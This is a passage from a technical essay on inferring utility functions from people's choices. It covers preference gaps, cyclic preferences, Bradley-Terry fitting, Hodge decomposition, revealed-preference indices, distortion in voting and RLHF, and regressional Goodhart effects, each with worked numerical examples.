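Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that favours apples fits these purchases, but so does one that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence. We can favour the first only by restricting in advance what utility functions can look like. We could also refuse to extrapolate and keep only the list of comparisons, but, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, such a list gives little or no guidance in new choices.

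A utility function that covers only the listed outcomes can't identify a better one that nobody listed. Extending it to other outcomes makes it more useful, but its values there haven't been checked against any of the agent's answers. A system that searches for high scores will tend to pick those unchecked outcomes, so Goodhart's law is likely to apply.

### Pairs the agent does not rank

Sometimes the agent has considered both outcomes and still does not rank them, which is called a preference gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good.

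The usual way to tell a gap from indifference is the small-improvement test. Suppose we add $100 to staying. She prefers staying with $100 to staying without it, so if she had been indifferent between staying and moving, then by transitivity she should now prefer staying with $100 to moving. But $100 is probably too little to decide whether to emigrate. If she still has no preference, she was not indifferent, and her ranking has a gap.

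A forced choice hides this, and the logistic model goes wrong as it did with Cardiff and the free coffee. If she picks staying over moving 50% of the time, and staying with $100 over staying without it 99% of the time, the model gives staying and moving the same utility. It then predicts that she will pick staying with $100 over moving 99% of the time, but she still picks it only about 50% of the time.

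Asking about that third pair and refitting doesn't fix the model. With 100 choices per pair, the best fit puts staying with $100 at 0.74, moving at 0 and staying at −0.74:

| Choice | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with $100 over staying | 99% | 81% |
| Staying with $100 over moving | 50% | 68% |
| Moving over staying | 50% | 68% |

The fit is now wrong about every pair, and it ranks moving above staying, although she was evenly split between them.

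However, a failed fit does not prove a gap in her ranking. She might rank all three options every time she is asked, but care more about freedom on some days and security on others. That would produce the same percentages. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to let her answer "no preference" and then decide whether to believe the answer.

Another explanation is that she only notices differences in utility above a certain size. Dziewulski's *A comprehensive method for studying non-transitive indifferences and approximate utility maximisation* studies agents who may choose any option whose utility is not significantly below the best available. Suppose she doesn't notice differences of 1 or less, and her utility is 0 for staying, 0.6 for moving and 1.2 for staying and receiving $100. She then prefers staying with the $100 to staying without it, but has no preference between moving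 and either version of staying, even though a single utility function describes her.

We can test for this by improving the option twice. If she notices each $100 improvement, $200 raises the value of staying by more than 2. Moving can be at most 1 better than staying without the money, or she would have noticed, so staying with $200 must be better than moving by more than 1, which is enough for her to notice. If she still has no preference, a fixed threshold cannot explain her answers.

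Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people's preferences really are incomplete. They attribute this incompleteness to values that have no common scale, which is also why, when people can't rank two options, slightly improving one of them on a single scale doesn't settle the choice.

### Are gaps irrational?

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. People violate the other axioms too, but those at least look like reasonable ideals. He did not see why rationality should require an answer to every question, even about situations that are extremely complex or that a person will never face.

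The main argument against partial rankings is a money pump. Suppose the emigrant starts with the option of staying and getting $100. Someone offers to swap this for the option of moving, and she may accept because she has no preference between the two. They then offer to swap moving for staying without the $100, and she may accept for the same reason. She would then have an option she likes less than the one she started with.

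This is weaker than the money pump against cyclic preferences, because the stamp collector wanted every trade that ruined her, while the emigrant was only willing to make hers. The emigrant can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. Once she has traded away the option of staying with $100, she refuses to trade back to staying without it, and she loses nothing.

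Under her rule, once she has made the first swap, she always refuses to exchange moving for staying. An observer who began recording at that point would conclude that she prefers moving.

A subtler objection is that she may refuse offers that are only good together. Suppose she has two values with no common scale. One offer gains 3 on the first value and loses 1 on the second, and another loses 1 on the first and gains 3 on the second. She has no preference between accepting and refusing either offer on its own, so she may refuse both, although accepting both would have gained her 2 on each value. She can avoid this by considering the offers together, since she prefers the pair to nothing, but only if she knows that the second offer is coming. An agent with a single utility function that adds the two values with equal weight would have accepted each offer as it came.

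Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with those who think rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and suggest that developers could build AI systems whose preferences are coherent only within a limited domain. The arguments against gaps seem to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences has to plan more carefully, not that it must get rid of them. For inferring an agent's preferences, though, whether it has gaps matters more than whether it should, and a method that can only return complete preferences will never find any gaps.

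### Keeping every function that fits

Aumann showed that one utility function can still partly describe an agent whose ranking has gaps. The function always gives a preferred option a higher number, but it can also give one option a higher number than another when the agent doesn't rank the two. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent the gaps as well. If preferences over lotteries satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms, there is a set of functions such that the agent considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If one function gives the first lottery a higher expected utility and another function gives the second a higher one, the agent doesn't rank the two.

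Two functions are enough for the emigrant:

| | Favours freedom | Favours security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 7 | 5 |
| Stay with $100 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Move | 5 | 7 |

Both functions rank staying with $100 above staying without it, so she prefers staying with the $100. One function ranks moving above both versions of staying and the other ranks it below both, so she has no preference between moving and either version. Averaging the two functions gives 6 for staying, 6.1 for staying with $100 and 6 for moving, which again falsely predicts that $100 would make her prefer staying.

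The set also implies preferences that no ranking of the sure options contains. Suppose a third country is middling in both respects and worth 5.5 under each function. She has no preference between it and either staying or moving. But she would rather toss a coin between staying and moving than choose the third country, because the toss is worth 6 under both functions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several other representations that allow for gaps, including rewards with a separate number for each value and utilities that are intervals rather than points. Intervals are compact but can lose information that matters here. In the table, staying and moving both range from 5 to 7, so a rule that uses only the ranges can't distinguish them. If it ranks staying with $100 above staying, it must also rank staying with $100 above moving.

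A researcher can use the same idea to acknowledge missing data, by keeping every utility function compatible with the answers instead of picking the one that fits best. For the cures and ice creams, this means reporting the gaps within each group and declining to compare the groups. For an agent that ranks A over B over C, it means setting A at 1 and C at 0 and letting B take any value in between. This set of functions still supports some conclusions about lotteries. For instance, an even chance of A or B beats an even chance of A or C, because B beats C under every function. But the functions disagree about whether a certain B is better than any given gamble between A and C, so the most important question about risk remains unanswered.

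Lottery questions narrow the set. Suppose the agent prefers B to a 30% chance of A (with C otherwise), but prefers a 60% chance of A to B. Then B's utility lies between 0.3 and 0.6, on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. We can predict the agent's choice between B and any such lottery if the chance of A is at most 30% or at least 60%. The range in between may be there because nobody has asked enough questions, or because there is a gap in the agent's preferences. Further questions will shrink the range only in the first case, and we can't tell the two cases apart until someone asks them.

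Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count it as an advantage that these representations make hard choices explicit, and it is one for an adviser who can go back and ask the person. But a system that makes thousands of decisions with nobody to ask will need a rule for choosing when neither option ranks above the other, such as picking the one with the best worst case. In the emigrant's table, staying with $100 has a worst case of 5.1 and moving has a worst case of 5, so the rule would have her stay for the sake of $100.

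## What happens when the rankings contradict each other?

If an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no utility function can match its answers, but a fitting method will still assign a number to each option. How informative those numbers are depends on why the choices form a cycle. The agent may have made a mistake, compared the options on several dimensions, or judged each option by what it would miss by choosing it. The answers may also come from several people, each with a consistent ranking.

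### Mistakes

Suppose an agent ranks A over B over C, but gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently for each pair. Its answers form a cycle if it errs only on A and C, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if it errs on both of the other pairs but not on A and C, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total is e(1 − e), or 9% when the agent errs 10% of the time. Ten outcomes contain 120 groups of three, so this agent would produce about eleven cycles on average, even though its underlying ranking is consistent. An agent that answers by tossing a coin would produce about thirty. A few cycles are therefore only weak evidence that an agent lacks a utility function.

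Repeating the questions removes most cycles of this kind. If the researcher asks every question three times and uses the majority answer, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the expected number of cycles falls from eleven to about three.

### Comparing one dimension at a time

Repetition doesn't help if the agent follows a rule that loops. Take a gambler who ignores any difference of less than ten percentage points in the chance of winning, and then goes for the larger prize:

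| | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $50 |
| B | 36% | $46 |
| C | 42% | $42 |

She picks A over B and B over C because the chances in each pair look alike to her, so she chooses by the prize. Between A and C the chances differ by twelve points, so she notices the difference and picks C. She would give the same three answers every time.

The psychologist Amos Tversky used a rule of this type in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) to construct options that would lead people into consistent cycles. He studied such rules within a broader family, the additive difference model, in which an agent compares two options on each dimension separately and adds up the results. It considers x at least as good as y when

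Σ φᵢ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)) ≥ 0.

Here uᵢ measures how good an option is on dimension i, and φᵢ determines how much a difference on that dimension counts. If every φᵢ multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the sum splits into a score for x minus a score for y, so cycles are impossible. The gambler's preferences form a cycle because she ignores small drops in her chances, but two of these drops add up to one that is large enough to matter to her.

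Tversky's conclusion that some people really choose like this remained controversial. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) attributes the controversy to his statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. In later studies, one group of researchers reported cycles and another showed that noise could explain them.

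In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) tried to use response times to tell real cycles from noise. Their method extends the earlier result that response times can reveal which option has the higher value whatever the shape of the noise. They count a cycle as real only if the data reveal the preference in every pair in it. In two existing data sets on lottery choices, 19% and 14% of the cycles they could test this way were real, meaning that no transitive preference with noise added could produce them. The most common kind resembles the gambler's loop in reverse. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a lot more money, which brought them back to the lottery they started with.

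The natural fix for an agent like this is to model chance and prize separately. Each gamble's chance and prize, together with the ten-point threshold, predict all of the gambler's choices, which no single number per gamble can do. To learn what the gambler would choose on reflection, the researcher may only need to show her all three gambles at once.

### Regret

People also compare what they get with what they could have had. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, gives an example with three equally likely states of the world, where the numbers are utilities:

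| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose options X, Y and Z all offer a one-third chance each of 0, 1 and 2, and someone choosing between two of them feels joy or regret that grows with the square of the difference between their results. If she chooses X over Y, she comes out ahead by 2 in one state and behind by 1 in the other two. That gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so she prefers X. The same sum makes her prefer Y to Z and Z to X, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent between all three.

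Experimenters have seen such cycles in real choices. *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2021) describes an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden with three states, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Option A paid 18 in the first state and nothing otherwise, B paid 8 in the first two states and nothing in the third, and C paid 4 in all three. A significant number of people chose A over C, C over B, and B over A.

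People whose choices cycle over small stakes might not do the same with their savings. In the standard version of regret theory, which weights each regret by its probability, a single cycle implies cycles everywhere, among similar gambles and among very different ones. Bikhchandani and Segal doubt this. A difference of 8 may well feel more than twice as large as a difference of 4, but it is harder to believe that a difference of 8,000 feels more than twice as large as one of 4,000. They construct a version of the theory in which cycles occur among gambles that are close together and disappear among gambles that are far apart. This shows that small-stakes cycles needn't carry over to large stakes, though it isn't evidence that they don't.

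One way to account for regret is to describe outcomes in more detail. Getting nothing when you could have had 2 is a different outcome from getting nothing when you could have had 1. Once the list of outcomes distinguishes them, the X compared with Y is no longer the same option as the X compared with Z. *Rational inference of relative preferences* takes a related approach, treating desirability as a comparison among the options on offer instead of a fixed score for each. But this leaves many more values to estimate. With a separate value for every pair, the fitted function would do little more than repeat the data, and it couldn't predict choices within new pairs.

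### Several orders added together

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how voters with consistent preferences can produce an inconsistent majority. Suppose three voters rank three candidates as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and the majorities form a cycle even though nobody has made a mistake. More votes from the same people would only confirm the cycle.

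The best repair here is to fit a separate utility function to each voter instead of pooling their choices. If the group needs a single order, someone has to decide how to weigh the voters against each other, because the choices alone don't determine the weights.

One person can produce the same data. If she holds each of the three orders a third of the time, perhaps depending on her mood, she will pick A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A language model that learned from many people's writing might be in a similar position.

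### Telling the causes apart

If the researcher has asked each question many times, they can add up the proportions of times the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Any transitive order satisfies at most two of these three preferences, so an agent that switches between transitive orders can have a total of at most 2, which is the total for Condorcet's voters.

Mistakes can push the total higher. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, someone ranks A over B over C but errs 5% of the time on A against B, 5% on B against C, and 25% on A against C. Her total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. But if an agent never errs more than half the time on any pair, each order can contribute at most 1 + 1 + 0.5, so no combination of switching and mistakes can take the total past 2.5. The gambler, who always follows her rule, has a total of 3.

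The limit of 2.5 depends on that assumption about mistakes, which fails for the agent that usually picked X even though Y was worth more to it on average. This is why Alós-Ferrer and colleagues needed response times. If the researcher asks each question only once, every cycle has a total of 3, whatever caused it.

### Equal values for a balanced cycle

The Bradley-Terry model treats all contradictions as noise. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time. The best fit gives each outcome as many expected wins as it had in the data. Here every outcome wins as often as it loses, so all three get the same value, and the model predicts an even split for each pair. An agent that chooses by coin toss gets the same fitted utilities.

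In a toy experiment with a longer list, the neural network that learned evenly spaced utilities from error-free comparisons still recovered the correct order when 10% of the choices were random. When the choices contained a loop, it recovered a reasonable approximation of the order but placed the utilities closer together near the loop.

If the loop is noise, the squeezing might supply some of the distances that would otherwise take lottery questions to measure, because an agent that can't reliably tell two outcomes apart probably values them similarly. This fails if the loop comes from strong preferences on different dimensions. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A 99% of the time, and would pay a good deal each time to get her choice, also ends up with three equal values, because each outcome's wins and losses cancel out however much she cares.

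A researcher can use the small-improvement test to check whether two options have equal fitted values because they are close in value to the agent. If it takes a large bonus to change which option the agent usually picks, the equal fitted values have some other cause.

A computer can always find the best-fitting utility function, however contradictory the choices are, so getting one back proves nothing. What matters is how well it fits. We can compare its average loss per choice with two benchmarks, the loss from predicting a coin toss every time and the loss from giving each pair its own observed frequency:

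| A over B, B over C, C over A | Coin toss | Best utility function | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| 90%, 90%, 60% | 0.693 | 0.652 | 0.441 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

For the balanced cycle, the utility function predicts the choices no better than a coin flip, although they are highly predictable. In the second row it achieves about 16% of the possible improvement. In the last row its loss is as high as in the first, but no model could do better because the agent is choosing at random, so a high loss alone doesn't show that an agent has cycles.

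### Reversing as few choices as possible

We can resolve a cycle by finding the order that contradicts the fewest choices, instead of averaging. In a cycle of three options, this means overruling one of the three preferences. If the preferences are equally strong, three orders fit the data equally well. This method suits an agent that has a real order of preference but makes a few mistakes, because it discards the mistakes and keeps the other choices.

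Finding that order is hard. Twenty outcomes have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, too many for a computer to check. *Ranking tournaments* (Alon, 2006) proves that the problem is NP-hard, even when the data include every pair. In practice, this means that nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly for long lists, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An approximate answer is easier to find. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) considers a chess tournament in which everyone has played everyone else, and counts an upset whenever a lower-ranked player has beaten a higher-ranked one. It gives an algorithm that finds a ranking with as close to the fewest possible upsets as desired, in a time that grows manageably with the number of players.

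### Splitting the data into a utility and a cycle

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, propose keeping the contradiction and measuring it. They start with a margin for each pair, which is how much one outcome beats the other, and split the margins into two parts. The first part comes from a utility function, so each margin is the difference between two outcomes' utilities, and the margins around any loop add up to zero. The second part is purely cyclic, so each outcome's gains over some outcomes equal its losses to others. This split is called the Hodge decomposition, after a theory in geometry.

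Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. If every pair has been compared equally often, the best utility values in the least-squares sense are averages. We add up each outcome's margins and divide by the number of outcomes. A gets (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B gets (−3 + 3)/3 = 0, and C gets (−3 + 1)/3 = −2/3. Subtracting the margins that these values imply leaves the cyclic part:

| | Observed margin | Utility part | Cyclic part |
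|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| B over C | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |
| Sum of squares | 19 | 8/3 | 49/3 |

The values 2/3, 0 and −2/3 give an evenly spaced ranking, but they leave out the cyclic part, which accounts for 49/3 of the squared total of 19, or about 86%. They also imply that A beats C by 4/3, when C actually beat A by 1. An agent whose original margins were 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3 would get the same three values with no cyclic part, so publishing only the values hides the difference between the two agents.

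Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the size of the leftover part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If the leftover part is large, they see no reason to think the utility part is more informative than the cycle. They also stress that cycles are not necessarily errors, since they can arise when a group votes or when a person applies several criteria.

The certificate also depends on the scale used for the margins, which can be differences in ratings, differences between probabilities, or log-odds as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the margins of 3, 3 and 1 are log-odds, the agent picks A over B and B over C about 95% of the time, and C over A about 73%. Measuring the same choices by differences in probability raises the cyclic share from 86% to 93%.

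Data can also have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. If A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3 and A beats C by 1, the order is transitive, but the cyclic share is 44% because A's margin over C is much smaller than the 6 that the two steps add up to. The emigrant who strictly preferred staying with $100 to staying without it, but was evenly split between moving and each of those options, has a cyclic share of one third on the log-odds scale. A large share is therefore a sign that one number per outcome is not enough, and it can come from a preference gap as well as a loop.

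It also matters where the contradictions lie. Jiang and colleagues imagine asking gourmets to compare hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also caviar, foie gras and truffles. The gourmets' preferences may be cyclic within each group even if nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. The ranking then reliably orders the two groups but not the foods within them. The method detects this by further dividing the cyclic part into loops of three outcomes and longer loops in which every fully compared group of three is consistent. Longer loops of this kind can exist only when some comparisons are missing.

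The same mathematics describes currency markets. If the margins are logarithms of exchange rates, the currencies have consistent prices exactly when nobody can profit by trading around a loop. A cyclic part is an opportunity for arbitrage, much like the one behind the stamp collector's losses.

Least squares and fewest reversals can disagree even when the majority is consistent. Suppose three people rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C by five to zero, so the order A, B, C agrees with every majority. But the margins of 1, 1 and 5 give least-squares values of 2/3 for A, 4/3 for B and −2 for C, which puts B first. Some would call that a mistake because A beats B directly, while others would point out that nobody ranks B last. With complete data like this, least squares gives the same order as the Borda count, a points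 system that voting theorists have argued about since the eighteenth century.

### Keeping only what survives

Nishimura is more cautious. He assumes the agent has a complete and transitive preference but makes mistakes in showing it, and he allows gaps in the inferred ranking where the choices conflict too much. His rule, the transitive core, keeps a preference for x over y only if no third outcome z conflicts with it. An outcome z conflicts if the agent considers y at least as good as z and z at least as good as x, and at least one of these preferences is strict.

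He proves that this is the only rule that meets six requirements. For example, it must never infer a preference that the choices don't show, and it must keep every observed preference that isn't part of a cycle. When three outcomes form a simple cycle, the rule keeps none of the preferences among them.

The methods are easiest to compare on a case where the culprit seems obvious. Suppose an agent ranks A over B over C over D over E consistently, except that it picks E over A:

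| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | A, B, C, D, E |
| Least squares, Bradley-Terry | A and B level, then C, then D and E level |
| Transitive core | B, C, D in that order, with A and E unranked |

If the choice of E over A was a slip, the fewest-reversals order is correct, and the transitive core discards a lot of good information. If the agent really does prefer E to A, the transitive core is the only one of these results that isn't wrong about A and E. The ten answers don't show which is the case, so the choice of method depends on what the researcher believes about the agent's mistakes.

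The transitive core works particularly well when the agent fails to notice small differences. Consider the emigrant whose utilities were 0 for staying, 0.6 for moving and 1.2 for staying with $100, and who didn't notice differences of 1 or less. She reports no preference between moving and staying. But she prefers staying with $100 to staying without it, and doesn't prefer it to moving, so moving must be better than staying without it. Similar reasoning shows that staying with $100 is better than moving, so the transitive core recovers her whole order.

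An emigrant with a real preference gap would give the same answers. If the researcher records her "no preference" as indifference, the rule will rank moving above staying for her too, and this time the ranking is false. Nishimura notes that the theorem needs complete preferences and that no rule satisfies all six requirements once the data can have gaps.

### How economists grade inconsistency

Economists who study shoppers know the prices, so they can measure the size of a contradiction in money. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she considers the first at least as good. If the other basket was cheaper and she always wants more, she reveals a strict preference for the first. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles that include a strict preference. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved in effect that a finite set of purchases satisfies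 this condition exactly when some utility function that increases with every good could have produced it.

Real shoppers often fail, sometimes by pennies. Afriat later proposed an efficiency index that measures by how much. Suppose a shopper makes two trips:

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Buys | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $10 | $9 |
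| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 3 apples, 3 oranges | $9 | $8 |

Each day she passed up the other day's basket although it was cheaper, so her choices contradict each other. To calculate the index, we count a basket as passed up only if it cost less than a certain fraction of what she spent that day, and lower that fraction until the contradiction disappears. Monday's alternative cost 90% of what she spent, and Tuesday's about 89%. When the fraction reaches 90%, Monday's alternative no longer counts as passed up and the contradiction disappears, so her index is 0.9. A fully consistent shopper scores 1. Roughly speaking, a single utility function can explain this shopper's choices if we suppose she was willing to waste a tenth of her budget.

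The index reflects only the most serious contradiction, so one careless purchase can sharply lower the score of an otherwise consistent shopper. A shopper can also get a high score whatever she buys, if her budget grows so much between trips that she could never have afforded the later baskets earlier. Researchers therefore compare the scores of real shoppers with those of simulated ones who choose at random from the same budgets.

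A perfect score shows that some utility function fits the rankings, but it doesn't show that the function describes what the agent values. An agent that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet would also get a perfect score, because its choices never contradict each other.

Comparisons between plain outcomes have no prices, so Afriat's index doesn't apply to them directly. A cruder measure is the smallest share of answers we would have to discard to make the rest consistent, which is one in ten for the agent that picked E over A. A contradiction about life and death counts the same as one about ice cream, because this measure doesn't reflect the stakes.

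## What happens when the fitted utility is optimised?

If an agent knows which outcome each option leads to, and the fitted utilities rank those outcomes correctly, the spacing between the utilities doesn't affect its choice. An optimiser picks A whether the utilities of A, B and C are (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0.1, 0), because A has the highest utility either way. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *The reverse Goodhart problem* notes that agents maximising V, log V and e^V will all act alike unless outcomes are uncertain.

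The order does have to be right, and fitting doesn't guarantee it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that a Bradley-Terry fit of such a model can rank B above A even if everyone prefers A to B. The same weights score every answer, so the weights that best fit the data overall may get one pair wrong.

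The spacing between utility values matters once the optimiser has to weigh one gain against another, as with the gamble over A, B and C and the averages in the happiness surveys.

### Averages over many cases

Training a language model also involves averages, because any change to the model alters its answers to many prompts at once, improving some and worsening others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred model.

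They start with a single developer whose preferences over whole models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It follows that the developer values a model at

Σ P(answer | prompt) × r(prompt, answer),

summed over all prompts and answers, where r is the utility of giving that answer to that prompt. The data record which of two answers to the same prompt the developer prefers, for as many pairs as anyone likes.

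Two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and Model 2 writes the better cover letter. Ann and Ben are two developers who agree on both points, but they care about them to different degrees:

| | Model 1's advantage on the medical question | Model 2's advantage on the letter | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

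Ann and Ben supply identical data, so any method will give them the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

The theorem depends on ordinal data including only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Ann could settle the matter with a comparison across prompts, by saying that she would rather fix the medical answer than the letter. Lottery questions are comparisons too. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often ordinal methods choose badly.

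Whitfill and Slocum argue that people would avoid a spelling mistake about as reliably as dangerous medical advice. As in the free coffee example, choice frequencies would then not reveal how much each improvement matters, contrary to what a defender of the Bradley-Terry model could claim. Most data sets also compare any two answers only once, which gives no frequency for that pair.

The trade-offs occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while training a model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

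Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The training method then fits the differences in utility to the stated amounts. With enough data, this selects the best model, provided that each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller and the stated amounts are accurate. However, nobody actually paid, and people may state larger amounts when the money is hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which assumes that all five cared equally strongly overall.

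In the most direct of three experiments testing this idea, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for payments and 33% for comparisons. So comparisons alone usually gave the right answer here, but they did badly when the size of the differences mattered.

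In the second experiment, a reward model played the part of the human. Training on its exact utility differences gave a 50% higher average reward than training on its comparisons. This shows what perfect cardinal data would be worth, rather than what people can supply. The third experiment used the real payments, and the gains were smaller:

| | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
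| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The model trained on payments was about as accurate overall, but more accurate on the pairs that people cared about. It got worse at style, as we should expect if the method was making the intended trade-off.

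### Totals over several people

A group faces the same problem when it wants the option with the highest total utility. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two options and an evenly split group. In a slightly modified version, 51 out of 100 people prefer a to b but hardly care, and value both at about 0.5. The other 49 value b at 1 and a at 0. Total utility is then about 25.5 for a and 74.5 for b, so the majority's choice achieves about a third of the highest possible total. If the 51 had felt strongly and the 49 had hardly cared, the votes would have been the same, but a would have been the better choice by a similar margin.

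Social choice theorists call this loss distortion. It is the highest total utility available divided by the total utility of the option a method chooses, in the worst case consistent with the rankings. Suppose n people rank m options, and each person's utilities add up to 1. If the group picks the option that most people rank first, at least n/m people rank it first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. Its total utility is therefore at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 for ten options. The distortion of any rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance grows at least as fast as m², and the distortion of the Borda count has no upper limit.

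These are worst cases, and some structure in people's preferences helps a lot. For example, if people and options are points in a space and everyone prefers closer options, one voting rule always picks an option whose total distance from the people is at most three times the lowest possible.

A few numerical questions help too. In the example with 100 people, asking each person how much their favourite is worth is enough. The 51 say about 0.5 and the 49 say 1, so the answers add up to about 25.5 for a and 49 for b. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a group asks each person for the values of their top k options and picks the option with the highest sum, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/k. For ten options, the bound is 10 with one question per person and 4 with three.

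For long lists, a binary search finds how far down the ranking a person still values the options at least half as much as the favourite. Repeating the search for several other fractions keeps the distortion below a fixed limit for any number of options m, and the number of questions grows only as (log m)². The distortion stays bounded even if the answers are wrong by a constant factor. But adding up different people's answers still assumes a common unit between them.

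### What noisy choices recover

A group can also learn something about strength of preference from how often people reverse their choices. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this helps. In their model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by β. A larger β makes choices more consistent. At β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time.

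If each person answers only one question, then for any method there is some population in which the distortion is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The curve is to blame. If the chance of choosing x rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the average of everyone's choices would reveal the average difference. The logistic curve flattens out, so strong preferences count for less than they should.

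Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's choices, as though they came from a single person. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β, and can grow exponentially with β when the developer requires the trained model to stay close to the original, as developers usually do. Gölz and colleagues find that the distortion of Nash learning from human feedback stays at about β/2 with or without this restriction. This method looks for a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time to those of any other permitted model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) derives bounds for each group of users separately, since a good average can hide poor results for one group.

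### Four ways to break a proxy

Fitted utilities also contain errors, and choosing the option with the highest score tends to favour options whose utility is overestimated. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Random error alone is enough for the regressional mechanism. Suppose 100 outcomes are equally good, and a fit estimates each one's utility with an independent normal error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of these errors is about 2.5 on average, so the outcome with the highest estimated utility looks about 2.5 units better than it is. With 10,000 outcomes, the overestimate would be about 3.9 units.

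Choosing the highest-scoring outcome still helps if some outcomes really are better than others. Suppose the true utilities also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 outcomes then has an average score of 3.5, of which about 1.8 is true utility and the rest is error. With 10,000 outcomes, the average score rises to 5.4 and the average true utility to 2.7. A larger search therefore finds a better outcome, but its true utility is on average only about half its score.

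A researcher who knows this can halve every score's distance from the average, which corrects the forecast without changing which outcome ranks first. If some outcomes have been compared less often than others, their scores are less certain and should be pulled further towards the average, which can change the top outcome. For example, if 50 of the 100 equally good outcomes have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other 50 have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top score before correction almost always belongs to a poorly measured outcome.

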